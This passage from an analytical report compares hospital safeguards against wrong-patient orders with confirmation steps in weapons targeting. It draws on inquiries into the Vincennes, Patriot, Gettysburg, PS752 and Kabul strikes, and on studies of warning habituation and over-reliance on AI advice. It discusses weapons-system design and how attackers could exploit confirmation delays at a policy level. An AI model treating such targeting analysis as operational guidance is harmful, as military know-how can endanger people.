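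The studies took place in different hospitals, so small differences between the rows mean little. The table is still evidence against the assumption that a step must take extra time to work. For a weapon, the equivalent of the photograph would be a camera image or a plot of the aircraft's route that stays on screen beside the selected track. It would probably help less, because people recognise faces unusually well and a doctor has often met the patient, while radar tracks look much alike.

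Giving patients more distinct names can also help. Hospitals used to register newborns under names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". Columbia University reports that a neonatal unit reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 36 per cent by changing these to "Wendysgirl Jackson" and "Brendagirl Johnson". The current US guide, ONC's *Patient Identification* (2025), recommends using distinct names, having staff retype the patient's identity, or both in nurseries and neonatal units, where twins and triplets are common. Weapons designers could likewise require a demanding confirmation step only when two tracks are close together or have similar labels, sparing the crew the delay at other times.

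The guide's 2016 edition recommended letting doctors open only one patient's record at a time, since many errors followed a switch between records. A randomised trial described in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups* found about 91 errors per 100,000 ordering sessions with the limit and 88 without it. Doctors who were free to open several records usually had only one open when they ordered, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors got around the limit by borrowing colleagues' logins or giving orders verbally, and the revised guide dropped the recommendation.

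Barcoded wristbands are the hospital counterpart to IFF. In one analysis that Weatherford and colleagues cite, hospitals with electronic identification put blood in the wrong patient's tube less than a third as often as hospitals using manual checks. Some nurses bypass the check by scanning a copy of the wristband away from the bedside, so the computer records a correct match although nobody has checked the patient. A crew under pressure could similarly bypass a required hostile classification, for instance by marking every unknown track hostile at the start of a raid so that the weapons are ready to fire.

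### A block that delayed treatment

The wrong-patient trials provide little evidence about missed threats, because a doctor who has the right patient loses only a few seconds. A trial at two hospitals in Philadelphia tested a much stricter step. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* how their team tried to stop doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

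The team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. When someone in the first group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the computer blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" except in urgent need. To override the block, the prescriber had to call the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the second group, pharmacists called the prescriber about the risk, as was already the hospital's practice.

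The block worked as intended. Prescribers gave up the order, or at least did not repeat it within ten minutes, after 57 per cent of alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent in the comparison group. The ethics board had been so sure of the benefit that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the block from half the doctors.

The same board stopped the trial early, after about six months, because four patients had treatment delayed or omitted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two more went without warfarin, one for one day and the other for three. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But the block had affected only 52 patients, so one in 13 had a delay or omission.

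Strom and Schinnar could not say whether the block did more good than harm, because they had not counted how much bleeding it prevented. Armed forces would face the same problem with an interlock that requires a hostile label, since a justified shot that came too late is easier to identify afterwards than a mistaken shot that nobody fired. Prescribers used the pneumonia exception only seven times, which suggests that an exception is of little use if it is slow or overlooked. A weapon with this interlock would need a quick way to fire in self-defence, which "weapons tight" already allows, and crews would have to practise using it.

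Most alerts interrupt the prescriber without blocking the order, so a doctor with good reason to continue can do so at once. These milder alerts have a better record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing. The exceptions included the Philadelphia delays and a rise in infections after heart surgery at a hospital that had introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of antibiotics.

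### Whether the second checker checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it, but the evidence that this prevents errors is weak. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies reviewed did not establish whether the second nurse worked independently. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with two nurses and 2.98 with one. At those rates, double-checking would prevent one error in nearly 1,200 drugs, and the researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered in practice.

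The benefit is probably small because the second nurse seldom makes a separate judgement. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review published in 2026, describes observations in which nurses carried out more than 90 per cent of the required double checks, but only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded. Those checks did not significantly reduce errors, which is expected when the second check depends on the first.

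Nurses on children's wards said in interviews for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* that they had too few staff and too little time for the second check, and that it seemed pointless because they knew the patients and drugs so well. One nurse said of a dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The researchers who watched them called the process "performative at best". In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a proper double check, and 40 per cent missed a mismatch between the patient's wristband and the record.

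A second person can also make the first less careful. Garrod and colleagues mention a doctor who relied on the pharmacist to catch errors in orders entered in a hurry. Two people who each count on the other may together check less than one person working alone.

In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the original order before learning what the first nurse decided. The equivalent in air defence would be to hide the first operator's label until the second has classified the track from the sensor data. Shared networks such as Lattice show the second operator the label before then. Hiding it on the second crew's screen for a few seconds would slow the process somewhat, but judging by the hospital evidence, a check without that separation may be almost useless.

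### Warnings that people stop seeing

The effect of the Philadelphia block was strongest in its first three months and then declined steadily. Computer security researchers have studied such declines more closely, because browsers and phones show people the same warnings repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning, and fell further with each repetition. Habituation therefore begins well before a person has had time to grow bored with a prompt or cynical about it.

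The researchers then tested a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time, and people's responses to it faded much less. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern outside the laboratory. For three weeks, people installing apps on their phones saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings changed in appearance.

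A weapons designer could not copy this directly, because an operator under attack needs every button to be where it was in training. A prompt with a new layout could cause the slip it was meant to prevent, but its colour or borders could change safely.

Confirmation steps may work better if they draw attention to the most important fact. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Komanduri and colleagues showed people a long series of dialogue boxes in which one field contained nothing useful, and then put critical information in that field. People who saw versions of the box that temporarily disabled the risky choice to steer them towards the field were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw an ordinary box. For a weapon, the field might show whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, or whether it is sending a civilian transponder code. The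 designer would have to know in advance which fact will expose the error, and that is easier for fraudulent software than for an unidentified aircraft.

People do not ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of warnings about malicious sites and a third of those about a site's security certificate, while Chrome users continued past 70 per cent of certificate warnings. Browsers have changed since the study. The wide differences between these rates may come partly from how often the warnings were false alarms and partly from their design.

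### Thinking before accepting advice

Researchers studying AI assistance have tried changing when people see a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by replacing an ingredient. They tested three "cognitive forcing" designs for a simulated AI, which make people engage with a problem before accepting an answer. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Another had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only on request. Other participants saw the suggestion at once with an explanation, or worked without an AI.

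People in the forcing groups followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received a suggestion and an explanation immediately. They also liked the systems less, and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. If buyers choose weapons software based on operators' opinions, crews might reject the version that protects them best.

The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition. A forcing step may therefore do the least for operators who are most inclined to accept the machine's answer. An armed force could check this in its simulators before relying on the step for every crew.

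Deciding first does not always stop people from deferring to a machine. Holbrook's participants did so and still reversed most of their labels when the robot disagreed. However, they had to rely on memory, while people judging a meal could look at the picture again. On a weapons display, hiding the software's label until the operator has chosen one would slow the decision, so the design suits a single aircraft of uncertain identity better than a mass raid.

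### From patients to aircraft

The finding most likely to carry over to weapons is that requiring people to recall whom or what they mean to act on can catch slips while adding only a modest burden. The slip and its likely causes, such as interruptions and neighbouring items that look alike, are similar in both settings. The size of the effect may differ, because doctors face the prompt many times a day, while an air defence operator may go years without firing at a real attacker. Operators could therefore become less habituated to the prompt, unless exercises supply the repetition. If every drill ends with the crew confirming the target, they will learn to confirm by habit, so trainers would need to include tracks that the crew should refuse.

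Hospital patients also rarely pretend to be somebody else, whereas an attacker can fly along an airliner's route, imitate a civilian transponder or send decoys ahead of the real missiles. The confirmation step may then display false evidence, and showing it prominently would make the deception more convincing. An enemy who knows how long each confirmation takes can also send enough cheap drones to use up the crew's time. Retyping an identity for each of five targets, at 6.6 seconds per target, takes 33 of the 40 seconds that a crew might have to decide.

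Hospitals know afterwards who the patient was and can ask the doctor which patient the drug was meant for, which made it possible to measure errors and compare confirmation steps. A crew that has shot down an aircraft over the sea may never learn for certain what it was. Armed forces could still use the hospitals' method to study slips, in which an operator selects the wrong track by accident. They could search the logs of exercises and real watches for cases in which an operator selected a track for attack, cancelled, and chose a neighbouring track within seconds. A few interviews would show how many of these were errors. The search would miss cases in which the operator misidentified the aircraft and never changed their mind.

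## Inquiries into air defence errors

Mistaken attacks are much rarer than wrong-patient orders, but official inquiries have reconstructed a few of them almost second by second. In every attack described here, the crew or its software had misidentified the target as an enemy before anyone fired. The inquiries are therefore most useful for showing which checks the crew went through between that misidentification and the launch, and whether any of those checks gave the crew new information about the target.

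### USS Vincennes, 1988

When the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, its Aegis combat system was recording radar data, IFF replies and every button the crew pressed. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares those recordings with the crew's memories. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and Iran's air force.

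| Minutes after detection | On board the Vincennes | What the ship's data showed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" | 47 nautical miles away, 900 feet, civil IFF code |
| 3 | The identification supervisor announces a possible F-14 fighter | 34 miles, about 6,200 feet, civil code only |
| 4 | The ship asks a superior to agree to an attack; one officer suggests an airliner | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing |
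| 5 | The captain holds fire | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing |
| 6 | An operator begins to report falling altitude | 14 miles, 12,000 feet, climbing |
| 7 | The captain turns the firing key | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet, climbing |

Once the aircraft was over the sea, an operator gave it its first label, "unknown, assumed enemy", because the task force had a standing order to treat every track that started in Iran that way. The identification supervisor saw an IFF reply with a military code that Iranian F-14s were known to use, and told the whole team. A colleague then added the second label, "F-14", to the track on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

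The military reply probably came from a different aircraft. The ship's computer, which matched replies to tracks, never linked the military code to the airliner. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track, but the interrogator kept covering the airspace around the airport because it had to be moved by hand, and nobody moved it for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, and the failure to move the interrogator led to a mistaken belief about the target.

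The supervisor also checked the timetable of civil flights, which could have exposed the error, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history of the incident, adds that the room was dark and that Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

### What the ship's checks told its crew

The crew took several more steps before firing, starting with radio warnings to the aircraft. The investigation counts nine warnings and Cox counts ten, none of them on the air traffic control frequencies that the pilot was using. A reply to a warning can provide new evidence. Minutes earlier, an Iranian patrol plane had answered one by saying that it was on a search mission and would stay clear, and the ship did not fire on it.

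Flight 655 did not answer, and the ship's crew treated its silence as a sign of hostility. The investigators thought that the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency. Two of the warnings on the military channel also used the F-14 label, addressing an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", and an airline pilot who heard them would have had good reason to think they were meant for another aircraft.

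The ship also asked the task force commander to agree to an attack at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, provided the ship gave a warning first, but had no time to verify the identification. According to the investigation, the commander relied on the ship's reports that the aircraft was an F-14 and was closing, so the agreement depended on the crew's own identification.

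Better evidence was available nearby. An officer in the same room as Rogers saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing, stood up and told him that it might be an airliner. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. About 18 miles away, the frigate Sides was tracking the same aircraft, and two of its crew took it for an airliner because of its civil code. The captain of the Sides had also pointed a fire control radar at it, expecting that a fighter would react, but saw no reaction. No procedure required the crew of the Vincennes to ask for his assessment, and Cox writes that he judged the aircraft to be an airliner but did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture.

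The recordings also support reports that the crew fumbled the firing controls. When the aircraft was a little over 20 miles away, an operator pressed a button to request illumination, the radar beam that guides the missile. The system rejected the request because the officer coordinating air defence had not authorised it. The operator pressed the same button more than 20 times in about two minutes. Meanwhile, the coordinator pressed the wrong button five times when prompted to select a weapon, and pressed the right one three seconds after Rogers had turned the key.

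The ship's interlock required two people to act in the right order and delayed the launch procedure by about two minutes, but it never blocked a step because of the target's identity. It may have contributed to the misjudgement. Rogers's air defence adviser later cited as a sign of hostile intent that the aircraft had seemed to veer after Rogers ordered the illumination. The recordings show that the ship did not assign an illuminator to the aircraft until after the key had turned, so the aircraft cannot have been reacting to illumination.

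### The false reports of a dive

Rogers first heard of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire. His superior had agreed to an attack at 20 miles, but Rogers waited more than a minute longer because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. The delay might have saved the airliner if Rogers had received accurate information during it, but an operator began calling out that the aircraft was descending. The air defence adviser passed this on without checking the console in front of them, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. Rogers's large screen could not display altitude in real time.

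There are two explanations for the false reports. Navy medical staff who advised the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which an operator unconsciously distorts data to fit a conviction that a fighter is attacking. Dotterway's 1992 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, supports Rogers's explanation that the crew mixed up two track numbers. The Vincennes had first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted the Sides's number for it, 4131. The old number passed to a US Navy aircraft about 110 miles away. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft.

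The US Department of Defense found that no mix-up of tracks had occurred on the data link. But its timeline records that an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, while it showed a speed of 448 knots. Several crew members remembered the target flying at about 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded about 385 knots before the missiles hit. The match between the two higher speeds makes a mix-up plausible, but it does not explain why people who had the correct track on their consoles also remembered a descent.

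The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If stress distorted the operator's reading, a second person needed to check the altitude independently. If the crew used the wrong number, a step like the hospitals' retyping prompt might have helped, because anyone who typed "4474" would have called up the data for a friendly aircraft 110 miles away.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the F-14 label had made a difference. He argued that without it, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Since that report came from an operator who was sure the aircraft was an F-14, the label may have caused harm by changing how people interpreted later evidence. The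 investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if the ship's computer had been the only source of information.

Crowe's argument nonetheless poses a problem for confirmation steps. A crew allowed to fire on an "assumed" enemy does not need a stronger label, and a crew as convinced as this one would have applied that label if the rules had required it.

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. A US surveillance aircraft had reported the jet to the ship, but the Stark did not fire back. The rules were then revised to stress that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first, and the investigation lists the memory of the Stark among the pressures on Rogers.

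While the findings were still under review, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that they blamed the operators. The published report found no culpable conduct, and Crowe recommended changes to both procedure and equipment. He wanted a formal process for designating targets wherever airliners fly, and a senior officer to confirm any important report that arrives just as the captain is about to fire. He also suggested showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. These changes would have prompted the crew to recheck the evidence, unlike the interlock on the firing controls.

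### A Tornado taken for a missile, 2003

In the first days of the 2003 Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado bomber that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's computer misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar. The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them.

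The computer compared a track's flight path and other characteristics, including any IFF reply, with programmed criteria. Those criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Whoever wrote the criteria had therefore made the decisive judgement about what counted as hostile long before the flight.

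The battery challenged the Tornado by IFF, and a reply in the encrypted code would have prevented both the classification and the attack. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded the codes at the battery.

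The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, points out that the Tornado was flying with a second aircraft whose IFF worked. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to doubt that the track was a missile.

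The Cove also reports that the battery was under "weapons tight", so the rule requiring a hostile classification before release was already in force. The computer's classification satisfied that rule, and the rules on self-defence would also have permitted the shot. A machine-enforced requirement for a hostile classification would not have prevented it unless the requirement had excluded classifications supplied by software.

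Accounts of the time available range from three minutes to less than ten seconds, partly because they measure different things. The three minutes in The Cove run from the computer's classification to the destruction of the aircraft, so they include the repeated IFF challenge and the missile's flight. The Ministry of Defence says that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. John Hawley, a US Army researcher, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, but he does so in a passage about ballistic missiles and does not say when that time begins. The one-minute figure is the best guide to how long a confirmation step could have lasted, because it comes from the inquiry and refers to the decision itself.

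The board judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Even without a relabelling step, a short delay might have brought in enough new evidence to prevent the error. The Vincennes crew also waited, but received false reports. If the Tornado had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have allowed it to destroy the battery's radar and perhaps kill the crew.

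### Why Patriot crews trusted the system

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode with consent control and an automatic mode with veto control. The British inquiry says that the crew launched the missile at the Tornado, so a person made the final decision. That person had little information beyond the computer's symbol and an unanswered IFF challenge.

In early April, Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it. US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the main fighting. Nine hit ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft.

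*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) summarises a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board counted three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot instead of two. The third is probably the incident in which a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the battery had locked on to the aircraft. A count of Patriot's own shots would not include it.

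The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot defended. Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but because there were so few real threats, these errors made up 18 per cent of US engagements. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to 1. By the formula for the best threshold, a crew that considered shooting down a friendly aircraft and missing a missile equally harmful should have fired only on evidence about 4,000 times more likely to come from a missile than from a friendly aircraft. The right figure for any one track would have been lower, because most sorties never came near a battery or looked like a missile. Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, in which a much lower threshold would have made sense.

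An Army general asked Hawley's team to explain how such incidents had become "almost inevitable" in the air defence force. The team traced the problem to decisions made over decades. Developers had automated Patriot step by step and left the operators with whatever the software could not do, without working out whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not cover this. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, its units developed a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

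Patriot crews practised fixed drills and had little training in judging unclear cases. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

Hawley's most important finding for confirmation steps is that developers assumed operators would compensate for the software's known errors, and the Army relied on this safeguard without testing it. The design included a person's approval, but training taught operators to agree with the machine. The Cove draws a similar lesson for Australia, warning that poorly trained operators can make a heavily automated system fully automatic in practice.

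Hawley's team set out to explain how a whole organisation went wrong and deliberately left the details of each incident to the official boards. His account convincingly explains why the crews trusted the software, but it does not measure how much that trust contributed to either shootdown. The crew that shot down the Tornado also had an unanswered IFF challenge and a symbol that appeared to show a missile aimed at them, so some well-trained crews might have fired too.

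### What changed after the Patriot shootdowns

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over engagements, better information about the surrounding airspace, and training that included confusing and surprising cases. The Army revised the software and tried moving the decision to fire from a battery's two-person crew to a larger team at battalion headquarters. That team was supposed to have a broader view of the situation, but the Army still had to show that the team could decide in time.

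When the Army tested the new software and command arrangement in about 2006, Hawley found that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews had completed their scheduled training without reaching the required standard. Giving the decision to more people had not by itself made crews better at recognising a wrong classification. By 2007 the Army had begun to change its training to emphasise active thinking over drills.

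The British changes addressed the IFF failure. The Royal Air Force's reviewing commander recommended that every aircraft exchange a real IFF challenge and reply with a controller after take-off. Previously, ground crews had tested the equipment only before the flight. The commander also asked for a cockpit warning for any kind of IFF failure. Both changes make it less likely that a crew will face a friendly aircraft that does not reply to an IFF challenge, and neither adds time to the decision to fire.

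### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Two decades later, a ship's crew also mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. The cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024. The strike group had just attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had replied with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. As two F/A-18 Super Hornets approached the carrier to land, the Gettysburg fired a missile at each.

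TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an incoming cruise missile. The first missile the cruiser fired destroyed that jet after its crew had ejected. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet, whose crew had nearly ejected.

According to Air Force Times, a US military newspaper, the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly" before the attack. People on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so a track approaching the carrier seemed likely to be an enemy. The Navy has withheld the names of those involved, and no public account identifies who changed the classification from "unknown" to "missile". If a crew member changed it by hand, the attack happened even though that person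 had taken the step that a required hostile label would demand.

The checks that should have corrected the label were not working properly. The Link 16 data link had been down for about three hours that evening. IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks, and its faults included displaying stale data and failing to show replies in the secure Mode 5. The watch team did not know that IFF was faulty, so they could mistake a missing friendly reply caused by the fault for evidence of an enemy.

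A crew that doesn't know IFF has failed has no reason to look for other evidence or hold fire for longer. A confirmation step that displayed the latest IFF result would have made things worse unless it also showed whether the equipment was working and how old the result was. The fault affected other ships too. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem with how IFF worked with other systems existed "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

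Other sources of evidence were also weak that night. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on the surveillance aircraft overhead also had problems. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group and had not helped plan the night's strikes. Its captain was surprised to learn that some of the returning aircraft had received new orders to defend the ships.

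Under command by negation, people outside the cruiser could have stopped the attack, but the two missiles left within about a minute, too quickly for anyone to intervene. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report. TWZ adds that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

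The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the error to too little training together, poor cohesion across the strike group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. Backup here means colleagues challenging a doubtful decision. The crew lacked reliable information, and the people who might have objected did not do so effectively, but nothing in the public findings suggests that the crew lacked a chance to confirm the target.

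### Asking somebody else

In April 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and asked the other pilot to confirm. The second pilot answered "tally two", which meant only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as agreement.

This check could have been strong because a second person had a separate view of the aircraft. It failed because the second pilot could answer without naming the type of helicopter. The check would have been more useful if the second pilot had had to describe or identify the helicopters before hearing the lead pilot's opinion, as in an independent double check in a hospital.

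In January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had just fired missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq and expected retaliation. According to Iran's official account, the unit had moved and had not realigned its equipment correctly, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. The operator reported a target to the command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the permission the procedure required. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, criticised Iran's account as incomplete.

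If that account is right, the confirmation step existed only as a rule. The operator should not have launched without hearing from the command centre, but nothing physically prevented the operator from treating silence as a reason to go ahead. An interlock that needed a signal from the command centre would have blocked the launch. It would also have prevented the unit from firing whenever communications failed, which may be when a real attack is under way.

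Three US F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait in March 2026, apparently to friendly fire. No inquiry seems to have published findings on how the aircraft were identified. The opposite error appears to have occurred in January 2024 at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, where an attack drone killed three soldiers. Officials at first suggested that the defenders had mistaken it for a returning US drone.

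### Attacks that never happened

All these cases entered the record because something went badly wrong. If a confirmation step makes an operator notice an airliner and cancel the shot, there is usually no inquiry. If crews begin ten mistaken attacks and the step stops nine, the record will contain only the shootdown in which the crew completed the step and fired anyway, so the step will appear useless. The record would look the same if crews had begun only one mistaken attack and the step had done nothing.

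Inquiries can therefore show how a confirmation step fails, but they give little evidence of how often. They mention a few successful checks, but only incidentally. The day before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, another US cruiser, the Halsey, warned two Iranian aircraft by radio and they turned away. Investigators mentioned that encounter, and the patrol plane that answered a challenge, only because they were explaining what happened next. Thousands of similar exchanges must have ended without anyone writing them up.

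The record also contains little about the reasoning behind attacks that turned out to be right. Patriot crews trained to trust the software destroyed nine ballistic missiles as well as two friendly aircraft. If they accepted the computer's classification just as readily in all 11 cases, studying only the two errors would overstate the danger of that trust, and studying only the nine successes would hide it. The record of missed threats is similarly biased, because an attacker that crews ignore may attract no attention if it misses its target or turns back.

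Even a detailed inquiry relies partly on witnesses' memories, which the outcome can change. Several members of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet before or during the launch, but the recordings show it was above 12,000 feet and climbing. The investigators concluded that one of these witnesses was remembering its altitude from 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling towards the sea. Without the recordings, an inquiry might have accepted that the airliner was descending before the launch.

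Inquiries also judge decisions by different standards. The 1988 investigation found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information the crew supplied. The Gettysburg investigation judged the captain's decision against the "totality of information available" and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". Although the two situations differed, Rogers might have fared worse by the second standard, because his ship's computer held the correct altitude and IFF code throughout. The number of inquiries that blame the operator therefore depends as much on the standards they apply as on what the operators did.

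Air Force Times reports that the Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet that night but did not fire on it. No public account seems to explain why. Somebody may have checked the track again, heard the radio call, recognised the jet from restored data or run out of time. The event may be the most useful one for judging a confirmation step. If a deliberate check saved that aircraft, the Navy has evidence about what works under fire, from the same crew with the same faulty equipment, within minutes of the ship's two shots.

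## Mistaken attacks on ground targets

An air defence crew may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire. People planning an attack on a vehicle often have hours, and for a building they may have years, so there is time to check the target against new evidence. However, ground targets often reach the approver with a label that someone else attached long before. In those cases, a confirmation step can prevent a mistaken attack only if the approver can discover the error at the time of approval.

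### When every report agrees

In August 2009, a platoon of US Army Rangers was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Ramos (2026), who led the platoon, recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* that intercepted radio messages showed the enemy tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

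Ramos's three reports may not have been independent. The intercepts gave everyone reason to expect an enemy nearby, and the snipers and gunners then probably interpreted the same movement with that expectation. A different kind of evidence, such as the current position of every Ranger on the ridge, would have been more likely to expose the error. It is uncertain whether anyone could have obtained it quickly after 20 hours of fighting, with smoke drifting up the slope.

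Ramos uses the episode to argue against letting machines make lethal decisions in ground combat. It is unusual evidence for that view because the failed judgement was human. Ramos accepts that software could have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, and objects only to letting it make the decision. Ramos also suggests that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or the sky, where telling targets apart is "straightforward". The Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns suggest that identifying aircraft is harder than Ramos implies.

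### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. A suicide bomber had attacked the city's airport a few days earlier, and US forces had intelligence that another attacker would use a Corolla. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that US forces followed Ahmadi's car for eight hours.

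Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he calls the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. His team interviewed 29 people. The full report is classified, so most of what is public comes from his press briefing.

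Watching a target for longer improves accuracy only if the observers weigh the evidence correctly. Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, can make longer observation harmful. Suppose analysts start by thinking there is a 1 in 100 chance that a car belongs to an attacker. They then see the driver do eight things, such as stopping at an address or loading the boot, that an innocent driver is just as likely to do. None of these should change their estimate. But if they treat each one as twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an innocent driver, they will end up about 72 per cent sure that the car belongs to an attacker.

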